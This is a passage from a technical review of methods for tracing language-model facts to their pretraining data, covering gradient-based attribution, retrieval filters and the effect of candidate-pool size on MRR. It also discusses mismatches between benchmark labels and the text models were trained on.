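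A sample is better suited to finding what kinds of text influence an answer. Ruis and colleagues found that Wikipedia and trivia were among the most influential sources for factual questions, which is useful to know even if their sample missed the most influential page. Grosse and colleagues argue that a typical answer depends on many texts. For the eight queries whose influence scores they plot, no single sequence would have raised the log-probability of the whole answer by more than 1, and most would have raised it by less than 0.1. If hundreds of texts each contribute a little, a sample can still show what they have in common.

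### Influential texts that a filter removes

A word filter, by contrast, works well for rare facts, because an unusual name gets a high weight and few texts contain it. If only fifty passages in C4 mention a person, all of them will probably be among the 10,000 that the filter selects. But the filter misses texts that influence the answer without sharing its rare words.

Such a filter would probably keep only some of Chang and colleagues' results on C4. The biography of Alemayehu Mariam, which ranked first for the query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, shares an uncommon first name with the query. The passage saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw shares only "is named after" with the query about Disneyland. Thousands of passages that mention Disneyland would rank above it, so the gradient-based method would never score it.

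The filter may also miss texts in other languages. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English questions in influential documents written in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. A filter based on English words could match only the names and numbers in such a document. Grosse and colleagues used their filter for some results, but they warn that it hides cases where the model generalizes between texts that are related in meaning but share few words. It also makes queries hard to compare, because two queries may have different influential texts only because the filter gave them different candidates.

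The filter also keeps many texts that have little influence. Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence's influence falls to nearly zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the query. A word filter ignores order, so it gives a sequence the same score whether its phrases match the query's order or reverse it.

Deleting texts from pretraining gives some indirect evidence about what word-based searches miss. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that removed documents containing a fact's key terms, or documents that a search engine found for the fact. The removals consistently made the model less likely to learn the fact, but didn't always prevent the model from learning it. The model may have learned the fact from texts that the search missed, though it could also have guessed or inferred the answer.

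Researchers could easily measure the loss directly on C4 by counting, for each query, how many of TrackStar's top ten passages are also among BM25's top 10,000.

Bao and colleagues instead used an embedding filter, which selects the documents closest in meaning to the query. This should retain more paraphrases than a word filter, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a relevant top result doesn't show that the influence scores are any good when every candidate is already about the right topic.

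The problem affects Bao and colleagues' one case study with a Pythia-based model, dolly-v2-3b, which is a version of Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned to follow instructions. When asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered China. Bao and colleagues filtered the Wikipedia part of its pretraining data and ranked the remaining candidates by influence. According to the top-ranked article, fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition, and bakers in Kyoto, Japan, were making something very similar in the 19th century.

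The article is on topic, as the filter would ensure, but it contradicts the answer. It might still have contributed to that answer, because it also mentions that Chinese restaurants serve the cookies. Wikipedia is only a small part of the Pile, though, and this search left out ordinary web pages, where the false claim is more likely to appear.

Their fact-tracing scores come from BLOOMZ-560m and the Wikipedia sentences in TREx, not from Pythia, so the scores don't measure how well the method searches a pretraining corpus.

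### Searching text that the model may not have trained on

Choe and colleagues searched a random sample of 1 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They traced three models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-1.4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and expected the sample to overlap with the training data of all three. For none of them did they search the actual training set:

- GPT2-XL trained on WebText, which OpenAI never released. OpenWebText is an attempt to recreate it by the same procedure.
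- Pythia-1.4B trained on the Pile, which includes an extended successor to OpenWebText.
- Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens that Meta has not published. Choe and colleagues suppose that most of OpenWebText is among them.

A high-scoring page may therefore be one the model never trained on. This was avoidable for Pythia, because researchers can rebuild its exact training batches.

The study was mainly a test of speed. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, compresses gradients much as TrackStar later did. EK-FAC's gradients are too large to store, so it has to recompute them for every few queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to compare 256 queries with the billion tokens. By their throughput figures, LoGRA needs about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients, then less than two hours for the 256 queries.

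The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At that rate, C4 would need about 560 terabytes, nearly six times as much as TrackStar's index. Choe and colleagues write that storage, not computing power, limited them to 1 billion tokens.

Choe and colleagues judged the results on these three models by reading them, so there are no scores for how often LoGRA found a supporting passage. Many of the top texts for Llama 3 were clearly related to its output. For example, when it described a product for manipulating dreams, the top result was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. The results for Pythia were more often unrelated. Choe and colleagues suggest that Pythia's outputs may have been too incoherent to trace, or that the sample didn't contain any similar text. The sample is less than 0.4% of the size of Pythia's training data, so the second explanation is quite plausible for unusual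 outputs.

### Scoring texts without storing their gradients

The Bergson library that Quirke and colleagues describe can search a corpus without building an index. It computes the gradient of each training text, scores it against a fixed set of queries, saves the scores and discards the gradient. One query's scores for all of C4 would take about 1.5 gigabytes. Because the library doesn't store the gradients, it doesn't need to compress them.

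With streaming, every new set of queries requires another pass through the corpus. At the prices above, each pass through C4 with an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $38,000, compared with $25,000 to store TrackStar's index for a year. Streaming makes sense for someone who knows all the queries in advance, but storing the index is cheaper for investigating a model's mistakes as they come up.

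Quirke and colleagues also tested how well four methods predict the effects of changing the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. For each query, they added up the scores of the texts in each subset and checked how well the totals predicted the retrained models' losses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the retrained models perfectly by loss.

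| Method | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with full gradients | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is almost perfect because it trains the model again, saving its state along the way, and works backwards through the whole run to calculate how each text affected the model's output for the query. For pretraining, this would take at least as much compute as training the model a second time. TrackStar, which Quirke and colleagues consider best suited to very large datasets, has the lowest correlation of the four methods.

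TrackStar can still be useful for tracing facts despite its low correlation on this test. The test adds up the scores of thousands of texts, so it depends on how large each text's effect is, and TrackStar discards much of that information when it divides by the length of each gradient. Fact tracing needs only the top of the ranking to be right, and on C4, TrackStar's top ten passages raised the probability of the answer more than BM25's or Gecko's did. But the low correlation is a reason to be cautious about a text's exact position in the ranking, and about treating TrackStar's scores as estimates of the effect of removing the text.

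### The Pile and Dolma

No published study appears to have used gradients to search the whole Pile or the whole of Dolma for the source of a fact. The closest work is *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the public checkpoints of six Pythia models of different sizes to estimate which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training. These estimates aren't tied to any particular query, so they can't show which documents a model learned a given fact from.

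Quirke and colleagues don't report searching a whole corpus either. They measured the speed of gradient collection on 10 million tokens. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of attribution software, includes models of up to 110 billion parameters, but each speed test covers only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about 1/600,000 the size of C4.

Cost alone doesn't explain the gap for the Pile. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. Storing one gradient per sequence, compressed to the size that TrackStar uses, would take about 35 tebibytes, less than half as much as for C4. Computing the gradients for a model of around 8 billion parameters would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, or $71,000. The long sequences would probably make the results worse, because one sequence can contain several unrelated documents and the fact may be in a single sentence.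 For the 2 trillion tokens that the first OLMo models trained on, the same gradient computation would take about 118,000 GPU-hours.

Saving the gradients during training would take less compute, since training computes them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that collecting them this way makes training about 17% slower. It could also help with saturation, because it would record a text's gradient before the model had learned to predict the text. But the developers would have to plan for this before training begins, and save checkpoints along the way so that they could compute matching gradients for later queries.

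## How the number of candidates changes scores and rankings

Gradient-based searches have ranked between a few hundred and 365 million texts. MRR tends to fall as the pool grows, even if the method stays the same, and it falls faster for some methods than for others. A simple probability model shows how a larger pool can reverse the order of two methods.

### A formula for the expected score

Take the supporting passage that a method scores highest, and add *N* distractors to the pool. Suppose each distractor has a probability *p* of outscoring that passage, independently of the others. If *K* distractors outscore it, its rank is *K* + 1. On average *pN* of them do, so

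$$E[\text{rank}]=1+pN$$

The expected reciprocal rank takes more work, because the average of 1/rank is not 1 divided by the average rank. *K* has a binomial distribution, which gives

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\right]=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Since $\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}=\frac{1}{N+1}\binom{N+1}{k+1}$, this equals

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)\,p}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom{N+1}{k+1}p^{k+1}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

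The sum is now the probability that at least one of *N* + 1 distractors outscores the passage, which is one minus the probability that none does. Therefore

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{\text{rank}}\right]=\frac{1-(1-p)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,p}$$

The score depends largely on the product *pN*. When *pN* is small, the score is about 1 − *pN*/2. When it is well above 1, the score is about 1/(*pN*), so ten times as many distractors reduce the score to about a tenth.

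A pool of 300 therefore can't distinguish between methods that rarely make mistakes. With *p* = 0.0001 the expected score is 0.985, and with *p* = 0.000001 it is almost exactly 1. Among 19.6 million distractors, the expected scores are 0.0005 and 0.05, respectively.

### Two methods that change places

Suppose method A always ranks a supporting passage first on 60% of queries and has *p* = 0.1 on the rest. Method B has *p* = 0.0001 on every query.

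| Distractors | MRR of A | MRR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.613 | 0.985 |
| 3,000 | 0.601 | 0.864 |
| 30,000 | 0.600 | 0.317 |
| 300,000 | 0.600 | 0.033 |
| 19.6 million | 0.600 | 0.0005 |

B is far ahead in the small pool and nearly useless in the large one. The lead changes at about 11,000 distractors.

However, B has a better average rank than A at every pool size. Among 19.6 million distractors, B's average rank is about 1,961 and A's is about 784,000. A is still the better choice for someone who reads only ten results. But if the top 10,000 texts will be passed on to a slower method, B is better, because its texts will almost always include a supporting passage, while A's will include one for only about 60% of queries.

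The reversal can happen only if a method does much better on some queries than on others. If each method had a single *p* for all queries, the method with the lower *p* would have the higher MRR at every pool size.

The formula also shows that a larger pool alone could produce a drop like TRAK's, from 0.401 to 0.001. If *p* were 0.0074 for every query, the MRR would be 0.401 among 300 distractors and 0.000007 among 19.6 million. TRAK scored higher than that in the large search, as expected if *p* varies between queries. The two tests differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that pool size caused the drop.

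### Reversals in recommender systems

Recommender system researchers have debated the same problem for years. In a common test, they hide one film that a user liked and check how highly the system ranks it. To save time, many studies rank it against only about 100 random films.

*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) derived the formula above for this case. If the hidden film ranks *r*th among all *n* films, each randomly drawn film outscores it with probability (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1). The draws are independent by design, regardless of which recommendation system is being tested.

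Krichene and Rendle give an example in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* with 10,000 items and three imaginary recommenders, here called X, Y and Z. With one relevant item per test, the paper's "average precision" is the same as MRR.

| Recommender | True ranks in five tests | MRR, all items | MRR, 99 random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
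| Y | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| Z | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

Z is ten times as good as the others in the full ranking but comes last in the sampled one. With about 200 distractors the order is X, Y, Z, and with about 500 it is Z, X, Y. On real film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that the worst recommender got the best sampled scores.

Repeating the test with new samples doesn't reveal the error. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* reports that sampled scores vary little between runs but have a large bias that depends on the recommender, so a ranking can be wrong even when the scores have narrow error bars.

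AUC, the average share of distractors that score below the relevant item, still ranks methods in the same order when the number of candidates changes. With a single distractor, expected MRR is 1 − *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the distractor scores above the relevant item, so MRR ranks methods exactly as AUC does. In a very small pool, then, even a metric meant to measure the top of the list measures how well a method ranks the relevant item against typical texts.

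Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction scales up the observed rank. If the relevant item ranks $\tilde r$th against *m* random distractors, its estimated rank among all *n* items is

$$\hat r=1+\frac{(n-1)(\tilde r-1)}{m}$$

This correction improved the comparisons in their experiments but would not fix the comparison of A and B. With 300 distractors, B's passage ranks first 97% of the time, and the correction leaves first-place ranks unchanged. The corrected MRR would be 0.97 for B and 0.60 for A, which is still the wrong order.

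In *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) call this a "blind spot". An item that ranks first against 99 items drawn at random from 10,000 could be anywhere in roughly the top 100 of the full set. They propose doubling the sample repeatedly while the relevant item stays first, up to a fixed limit. For method B, seven doublings would give 38,400 distractors, at least one of which would outscore the supporting passage 98% of the time.

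Later work also questions whether the full ranking is always the right standard. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) point out that most datasets lack labels for most of the items a user might like. They ranked 97 versions of film recommenders using ordinary data, then compared the order with one based on much denser judgments from 51 users. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

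For lists of 100 films, ranking all candidates gave a τ of 0.43, against 0.36 with 1,000 random candidates and 0.18 with 1,000 chosen mostly for popularity. For lists of ten, the candidates chosen mostly for popularity gave the highest τ, at 0.29, slightly above 0.26 for all candidates. On a second dataset, of short videos, every design gave a negative τ. The results mostly favor using all candidates.

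Missing labels can also distort fact-tracing scores. Suppose ten passages state a fact but only one is labelled. A perfect method would rank all ten at the top. If their order is random, the labelled one has an expected reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.29. In a small random pool, the nine unlabelled passages would probably be absent, and the same method would score 1. MRR can therefore fall as the pool grows because labels are missing, even if the method makes no mistakes.

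### Larger indexes in document search

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, tested the effect of pool size directly. They started with the 7,433 relevant passages for 6,980 web search queries and added random passages until the index held 8.8 million. They compared BM25 with two embedding models that represent each passage by 768 numbers. One embedding model was trained with hard distractors, which are irrelevant passages that a word search had returned. The scores are MRR from 0 to 100, with any rank below tenth counted as zero.

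| Method | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.93 | 63.88 | 40.14 | 17.56 |
| Embeddings, trained without hard distractors | 88.99 | 71.06 | 42.24 | 17.34 |
| Embeddings, trained with hard distractors | 91.48 | 79.42 | 56.05 | 28.55 |

As the index grows, the model trained without hard distractors loses its nine-point lead over BM25 and ends up level with it. Reimers and Gurevych conclude that embedding methods get worse faster than word matching as an index grows. Whether this holds for the better model depends on the measure. It makes 42.5% as many errors as BM25 at the start and 86.7% as many at the end, but its final lead of 11 points is about the same as its initial lead.

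This effect may have helped BM25 overtake Gecko when Chang and colleagues moved from Wikipedia sentences to C4, since Gecko also represents each text with 768 numbers. It may not apply to gradient-based methods, which compare gradients and use far longer lists of numbers.

Adding documents can also change the scores themselves. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) describes a test in which a collection of about 100,000 documents grew tenfold. BM25 improved, probably because the larger collection gave better estimates of how rare each word is. Two embedding methods got worse, partly because new documents without labels counted as irrelevant. The order of the methods stayed the same, so a tenfold increase doesn't always change the ranking.

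### Where independence fails

Copies of a page break the assumption of independence, because if one copy outscores the supporting passage, they all do. The formula for the expected rank still holds, since averages add up whether or not events are independent, but the formula for the expected reciprocal rank doesn't. With *p* = 0.01 and 300 distractors, the expected rank is 4 either way. The expected reciprocal rank is 0.32 if the distractors are independent, but 0.97 if they are three pages with a hundred copies each, because 97% of the time none of the three pages outscores the passage.

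A random sample of a few hundred texts from a web corpus will rarely contain two copies of the same page, so the formula can fit the sample well and still give the wrong MRR for the full search.

Pages that score highly for every query cause a different error. Suppose 19.6 million texts include 1,000 such pages. A random pool of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of containing one, so a test that uses the same pool for every query would probably show no problem, however many queries it included. In a full search, all 1,000 pages would outrank every supporting passage, so none of those passages could rank above 1,001st. Long texts behave roughly this way when they are scored by raw gradient dot products.

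Very short documents may have a similar effect in document search. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) found that short, low-quality arguments badly hurt many embedding-based and other neural methods. Removing very short arguments and adding missing labels raised the methods' scores by up to 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Even when distractors are independent, assuming the same *p* for every query can give badly wrong predictions. Reimers and Gurevych also added random strings of letters to an index. Their better embedding model ranked at least one string above the relevant passage for 2.12% of queries with 100,000 strings, and for 7.03% with 100 million. If every query had the same *p*, a thousand times as many strings would have raised the failure rate from 2.12% to nearly 100%. Since the strings were random, the smaller increase probably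 means that a few queries are very vulnerable and most are hardly vulnerable. Such differences between queries can change the ranking of methods as the number of candidates grows.

### A small pool can be hard

The number of distractors matters less if the pool includes the highest-scoring ones. With method B, about 1,960 of 19.6 million texts outscore the supporting passage on a typical query. If a pool contained the 300 highest-scoring of these, B's MRR would be 0.003, compared with 0.985 for 300 random distractors. A's MRR would be 0.601 with a pool made the same way. The scores from these two small pools are not exact, but they put the methods in the correct order.

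Such distractors are hard to find without searching the whole corpus first. Popular items make harder distractors than random ones in recommender tests, but *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) found that using them still doesn't recover the true rank. In *Corpus Subsampling* (2025), Fröbe, Parry and colleagues instead build small collections from the top results of existing search systems.

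Distractors found this way are hard for the systems that found them but may be easy for a new one. FTRACE's pools have this problem, so results on them can show that a method does worse than BM25 but not that it does better. Distractors written by hand can also be too specific. CATT's distractors are a severe test of gradient-based methods in a pool of a hundred texts, but a real corpus may contain few texts like them.

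In *CoRECT*, Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) tested pools of increasing size that contained hard distractors. Each of the 65 queries had ten relevant passages and 100 hard distractors, and random passages filled the rest of the pool. The relevant passages and hard distractors together made up about 70% of the smallest pool. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages that four embedding models ranked in their top 100.

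| Model | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 84.2 | 75.4 | 50.8 |
| Jina V3 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 44.2 |
| Snowflake V2 | 82.0 | 74.9 | 53.4 |
| Snowflake V1 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 50.9 |

E5 leads in the smallest pool and Snowflake V2 in the largest, but each lead is fewer than 20 of the 650 relevant passages. Jina's fall from second place to last is clearer, because it ends about 60 passages behind Snowflake V2.

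All four models lost about 30 to 40 points even though the hard distractors were included from the start. This may be partly because a hundred hard distractors are too few for a measure that counts the top hundred results. They can push a relevant passage out of the top hundred on their own only if at least 91 of them outscore it, so most of the losses probably come from other texts. A measure that counts only the top ten would probably have been less sensitive to the added passages.

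### Agreement on pairs of documents

To predict with less computation whether two methods would give similar results, researchers can compare their scores on a sample of documents. Schoenegger and Roth did this with 1,000 random training documents for each model and task. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

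Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. It exceeded 65% between families only when one method used word overlap and the other used embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth still found more agreement on pairs than the weak correlations between whole rankings suggested. They think this may explain why methods from different families often do similarly well in practical tests.

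Part of this contrast may come from how they measured it. Kendall's τ is itself based on pairs. If two methods order a share *c* of pairs in the same way and there are no ties, then

$$\tau=2c-1$$

Agreement on 65% of pairs therefore equals a τ of 0.30. But Schoenegger and Roth's test learns the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that puts 75% of pairs in the opposite order to another method counts as predicting 75% of them. If two methods agreed on 75% of pairs for half of the queries and on 25% for the other half, their average τ would be zero, but the test would give an accuracy of about 75%.

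Random pairs also reveal little about the top results of a full search. In a pool of 19.6 million texts, only about one random pair in a million includes any of a method's top ten. Two methods could therefore agree on nearly every pair and still have completely different top tens.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would fix the model, queries and labels and vary only the pool, from a few hundred texts up to everything the model trained on, with each pool containing all of the previous one. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval* (2022) builds pools this way for question answering, starting with the passages that contain the answers and adding random ones. It found that accuracy on a small pool doesn't necessarily track accuracy on the full corpus. CoRECT also keeps its queries and labels fixed, with up to 100 million passages. Both papers study document search,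 so neither traces a fact to a model's own training data.

In fact tracing, Chen and colleagues enlarged one pool from 10,000 to 100,000 texts and compared FASTTRACK with BM25, but neither method uses the model being traced. A fuller test would need gradient-based methods as well, and a few precautions:

- Keep every supporting passage in every pool, so that only the distractors change.
- Have the same judge label any passage that a method ranks near the top, so that unlabelled supporting passages don't count as errors.
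- Compute BM25's word weights and TrackStar's correction matrix once, from the full corpus. Otherwise the scores would change along with the pool.
- Build one series of pools from random texts and another from hard ones, taking equally many of each method's highest-scoring distractors.

The random series would need hardly any extra work after a full search. For each query, researchers could calculate the share of all distractors that outscore the best supporting passage, use that share as *p* in the formula, and average the results over the queries. This gives the expected MRR for a random pool of any size, with a small error because the formula allows the same text to be drawn twice.

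The hard series would show whether a benchmark could use a small pool, which takes less compute to search, in place of the full corpus. If the methods rank in the same order with 300 hard distractors as with the full corpus, but not with 300 random ones, the problem with small pools is which texts they contain. If the order differs even with the hard pools, researchers would have to search the full corpus to find out which method works best on it.

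## When benchmark text differs from training text

The labeled sentences in fact-tracing benchmarks come mostly from Wikipedia abstracts, but the models were trained mostly on web pages, books, code and papers. Even a pool of millions of sentences may therefore not contain the text from which a model learned a fact. Small tests and full-corpus searches differ in how closely their candidates match the training text, as well as in size.

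### Three mismatches

Suppose a model can state that the quarterback Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills, and a benchmark has one Wikipedia sentence labelled as support. That sentence may differ from the model's training text in three ways:

- Absence: the sentence isn't in the training data, and the model learned the fact from sports news.
- Unlabelled sources: the sentence is in the training data, but so are thousands of match reports that state the same fact and have no label.
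- Missing context: the model read the sentence in the middle of a long article, where earlier lines made clear who "he" and "the team" were, but the tracing method gets the sentence alone.

All three problems can affect the test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, because Chang and colleagues had trained their model on C4. In the fine-tuning tests, the models trained on the labelled sentences one at a time, but their pretraining data contained many unlabelled sources. Searching C4 removes the problem of candidates that the model never trained on, and it reduces the problem of unlabelled sources because the judge could accept any passage that a method retrieved.

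### Wikipedia's share of open corpora

Wikipedia makes up very little of the text that open models train on. The table uses figures from Gao and colleagues for the Pile and from Soldaini and colleagues for Dolma, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks share one entry.

| Corpus | Wikipedia text | Whole corpus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, each text counted once | 6.38 GiB | 825 GiB | 0.8% |
| The Pile, with its planned repeats | 19.13 GiB | 1,254 GiB | 1.5% |
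| Dolma | 4.3 billion tokens | 3,059 billion tokens | 0.14% |

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranks the websites in C4 by how much text they contribute. Google Patents is the largest, and Wikipedia is in the top 25. A complete copy of the English Wikipedia, at roughly 3.6 billion tokens, would be about 2% of C4, so Wikipedia's actual share is probably no higher.

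A given sentence can still be present when the share is small. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the text of several benchmarks, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found 53.6% of the sentences from QNLI, a benchmark built from Wikipedia. If the TREx sentences are similar, C4 lacks the exact wording of nearly half of them. More could be missing, because C4's makers discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, and many Wikipedia articles about little-known people and places are that short.

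Editors may also have reworded a Wikipedia sentence between the version that TREx annotates and the version that a model was trained on. C4 comes from a web crawl of April 2019, and *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes the copies of Wikipedia in both C4 and the Pile as out of date.

The wording of the queries is even rarer. Dodge and colleagues filled in the answers to LAMA's TREx templates and found only 4.6% of the resulting statements in C4. So a model that can complete "Mishal Husain works for" probably learned the fact from differently worded text.

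### How many training texts name both entities

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how many sources a fact might have. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training data, including the Pile and C4. The linking took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that name both its main subject and its answer. For many of the questions, the Pile has between 100 and 100,000 such documents.

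Only a third of the documents they sampled could be used to answer the question, though another 27% were relevant. If that proportion is the same at every frequency, each of these questions has roughly 33 to 33,000 supporting documents.

The facts in Chang and colleagues' test also have many possible sources. Of their 5,415 queries, 3,415 (63%) are about facts whose two names occur together in at least 100 C4 passages. The facts have an average of 2.5 labelled Wikipedia sentences.

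Later studies count name pairs in other open corpora, using different units of text:

- *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counts whole documents in Dolma. For pairs such as France and Paris, the count combines English and French pages, because both languages spell the names the same way.
- *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts the sequences that OLMo trained on, up to any chosen step. The results are slightly lower than whole-document counts, as one would expect if two names far apart in a document can end up in different sequences.
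- *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts single sentences, such as one that names both the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes. This is the closest to TREx's labels, but it leaves out facts spread over two sentences.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories occur in the pretraining data of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, are very common, but most are far rarer. One labelled sentence may therefore be a large part of the evidence for a fact about a small island state but a negligible part for a fact about France.

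The appearance of two names together is also an imperfect sign that a text conveys a fact. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes passages that connect a country to its capital only through a clue such as a colour, and mention other capitals equally often. Counting name pairs in such a passage would link France to London as strongly as to Paris. In fine-tuning experiments, models learned the factual association more easily from these passages than from plain statements, which mainly taught them that the two names occur together. If pretraining works the same way, some of the texts that taught a model a fact may look nothing like a labelled sentence.

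### A correct result that counts as an error

In the search of C4, TrackStar's top result for the cast of *Happily Divorced* was a news item that calls Fran Drescher the show's star. Suppose a benchmark pool contained this item, but the only label was on a Wikipedia sentence. Two invented methods might return these results:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News item calling Drescher the show's star | Labelled Wikipedia sentence |
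| 2 | Interview with Drescher about playing the lead | Page about divorce law |
| 3 | Labelled Wikipedia sentence | List of television channels |
| Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia label only | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank, all support labelled | 1 | 1 |
| Results that support the fact | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Method A scores a third as high as Method B, although it finds three times as many supporting texts. If the model never trained on the Wikipedia sentence, A has found two possible sources and B has found none.

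Having a judge read the passages each method retrieves avoids most of this problem, but the judge also makes mistakes. In a blind check of 100 passages that the C4 judge had accepted and 100 it had rejected, Chang and colleagues found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Just over half of the mistakes were borderline cases, in which the passage implied the fact without strictly stating it.

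### Sentences that the model read inside longer texts

A model usually trains on more than one sentence at a time. Pythia's developers joined the Pile's documents with no marker between them and cut the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). A typical Wikipedia article in the Pile has about 330 tokens, based on the Pile's average ratio of tokens to bytes. Pythia therefore usually trained on such an article alongside unrelated text, which could affect its predictions. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile went through part of it twice, and the second time a document could be in a different sequence, next to different documents.

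The gradient for a sentence depends on the text before it. In an article about Josh Allen, the sentence "He joined the Bills in 2018" can teach a model about Allen, but without the article it can only teach the model something about "he". Chang and colleagues usually leave such sentences unlabelled, so the one that taught the model the fact may be a distractor in the benchmark. Because its gradient is computed without the article, a tracing method would have little basis for ranking it highly.

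The C4 search keeps the context because TrackStar computes the gradient over a whole passage. But the judge scores three sentences at a time and keeps the highest score, so it would probably reject a passage that names Allen at the beginning and his team ten sentences later, even if the model could connect the two.

### LMEnt

Researchers can avoid most of these mismatches by pretraining a model only on text they have already annotated. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) did this with English Wikipedia, which came to 3.6 billion tokens. They trained 12 models, four at each of three sizes (170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters). The four models at each size went through the text one, two, four or six times.

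They cut the articles into 10.5 million chunks and never put two articles in the same chunk. They also recorded which chunks each model was trained on at each step, and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. A researcher can therefore compare a model just before and just after it was trained on text about a given person.

The annotations come from an entity linker, links added by Wikipedia's editors, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In the article about Josh Allen, they connect "Buffalo Bills", "the team" and one use of "Buffalo" to the football team, and another use of "Buffalo" to the city. Gottesman and colleagues annotated each article before splitting it into chunks, so a chunk that refers to Josh Allen only as "Allen" still has the right label.

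To test the annotations, the researchers used them to search for 1,000 entities and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge up to 100 of the retrieved chunks for each. At least 97% of the chunks mentioned the right entity, regardless of how many results were considered. When they searched for the exact official name instead, the share fell to 84% as the number of results grew. When they searched for any known name and ignored capitals, it fell to 27%, because many aliases are ambiguous, such as "City of Light" and "The Queen City" for Buffalo.

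The 27% figure is a reason for caution about Chang and colleagues' frequency counts, which also come from matching any known name and ignoring capitals. Requiring two names in the same passage should remove many of the errors, but counts for names that are common words could still be far too high.

The 97% measures whether a chunk mentions an entity, not whether it states a fact. To find support for Allen's team, a researcher would look for chunks that mention both Allen and the Bills, then check whether each one states that he plays for them. The test is also less reliable for indirect mentions. Leaving out the program that handles phrases such as "the team" hardly changed the results, but Gottesman and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which often failed to identify whom a word like "his" referred to.

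They also found that, for facts that occur often, the questions the 1-billion-parameter model answered correctly had a higher share of training steps whose text named both entities explicitly. This gives some support to benchmarks that label only sentences with both names. But it is a correlation, and it conflicts with the results of the fine-tuning experiments with indirect passages.

Gottesman and colleagues did not evaluate any tracing method. Evaluating one would take relatively little storage, since gradients compressed to TrackStar's usual size would need about 2.5 tebibytes for all 10.5 million chunks, compared with 87 for C4. Comparing the model trained on each chunk once with the one trained on it six times could show how much saturation affects the ranking with the same text.

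### DABGO's test on Wikipedia abstracts

Berdoz and colleagues scored tracing methods on a model similar to GPT-2 that was trained only on Wikipedia abstracts. The training set has 230 million tokens, cut into overlapping blocks of 256 tokens. The candidates come from this same set, so the pool contains every possible source.

Their own method, DABGO, asks how training on the model's output would change its predictions of the training texts. It takes ten steps that make the output *q* more likely, giving parameters *θ*<sub>−</sub>, and separately takes ten steps that make it less likely, giving *θ*<sub>+</sub>. The score of a training text *z* is the difference in its loss between the two models:

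$$\text{score}(z,q)=\left|L(z,\theta_-)-L(z,\theta_+)\right|$$

If the steps are small and their combined size in each direction is *ε*, then

$$L(z,\theta_+)-L(z,\theta_-)\approx 2\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)$$

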